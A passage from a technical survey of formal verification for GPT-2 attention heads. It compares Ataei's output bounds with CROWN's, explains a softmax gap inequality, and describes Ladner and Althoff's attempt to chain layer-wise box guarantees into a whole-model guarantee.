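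Ataei avoids sampling by defining the region around a head's own input vectors. This works for heads in every layer of GPT-2 small, and the resulting bounds on a head's output are tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. In a preliminary run, the optimisation software returned a value too low to be a valid bound in 230 of 60,154 cases, so Ataei calculates a bound that holds even when the software's answer is slightly wrong. However, the guarantee does not cover changes to the prompt, because Ataei does not establish which changes to the text keep a later head's input inside the region. Median computation time also grows quickly with length, from 22 seconds at the fifth position to more than six minutes at the thirteenth.

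By the softmax gap inequality, if one of n keys has a logit at least γ above all the others throughout the region, Ataei's simpler certificate overestimates the worst case by at most 4(n−1)e^(−γ)/(1+(n−1)e^(−γ)) times half the spread of the values. With ten keys, this factor is 0.23 for a gap of 5 and 0.002 for a gap of 10. Heads that attend decisively to one position are therefore easy to certify, and the difficult cases are those where several keys have similar logits.

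Connecting such local guarantees would give a guarantee for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose giving each layer a box of possible inputs and proving that the layer's outputs fit inside the next layer's box. They currently build the regions for later layers from sampled points, because sound bounds carried through attention layers "often become too conservative". In the example they report, at GPT-2's layer 6, the region they can verify is about five times too small for the layers to connect. To close the gap, they suggest longer computation, larger boxes or retraining parts of the model.
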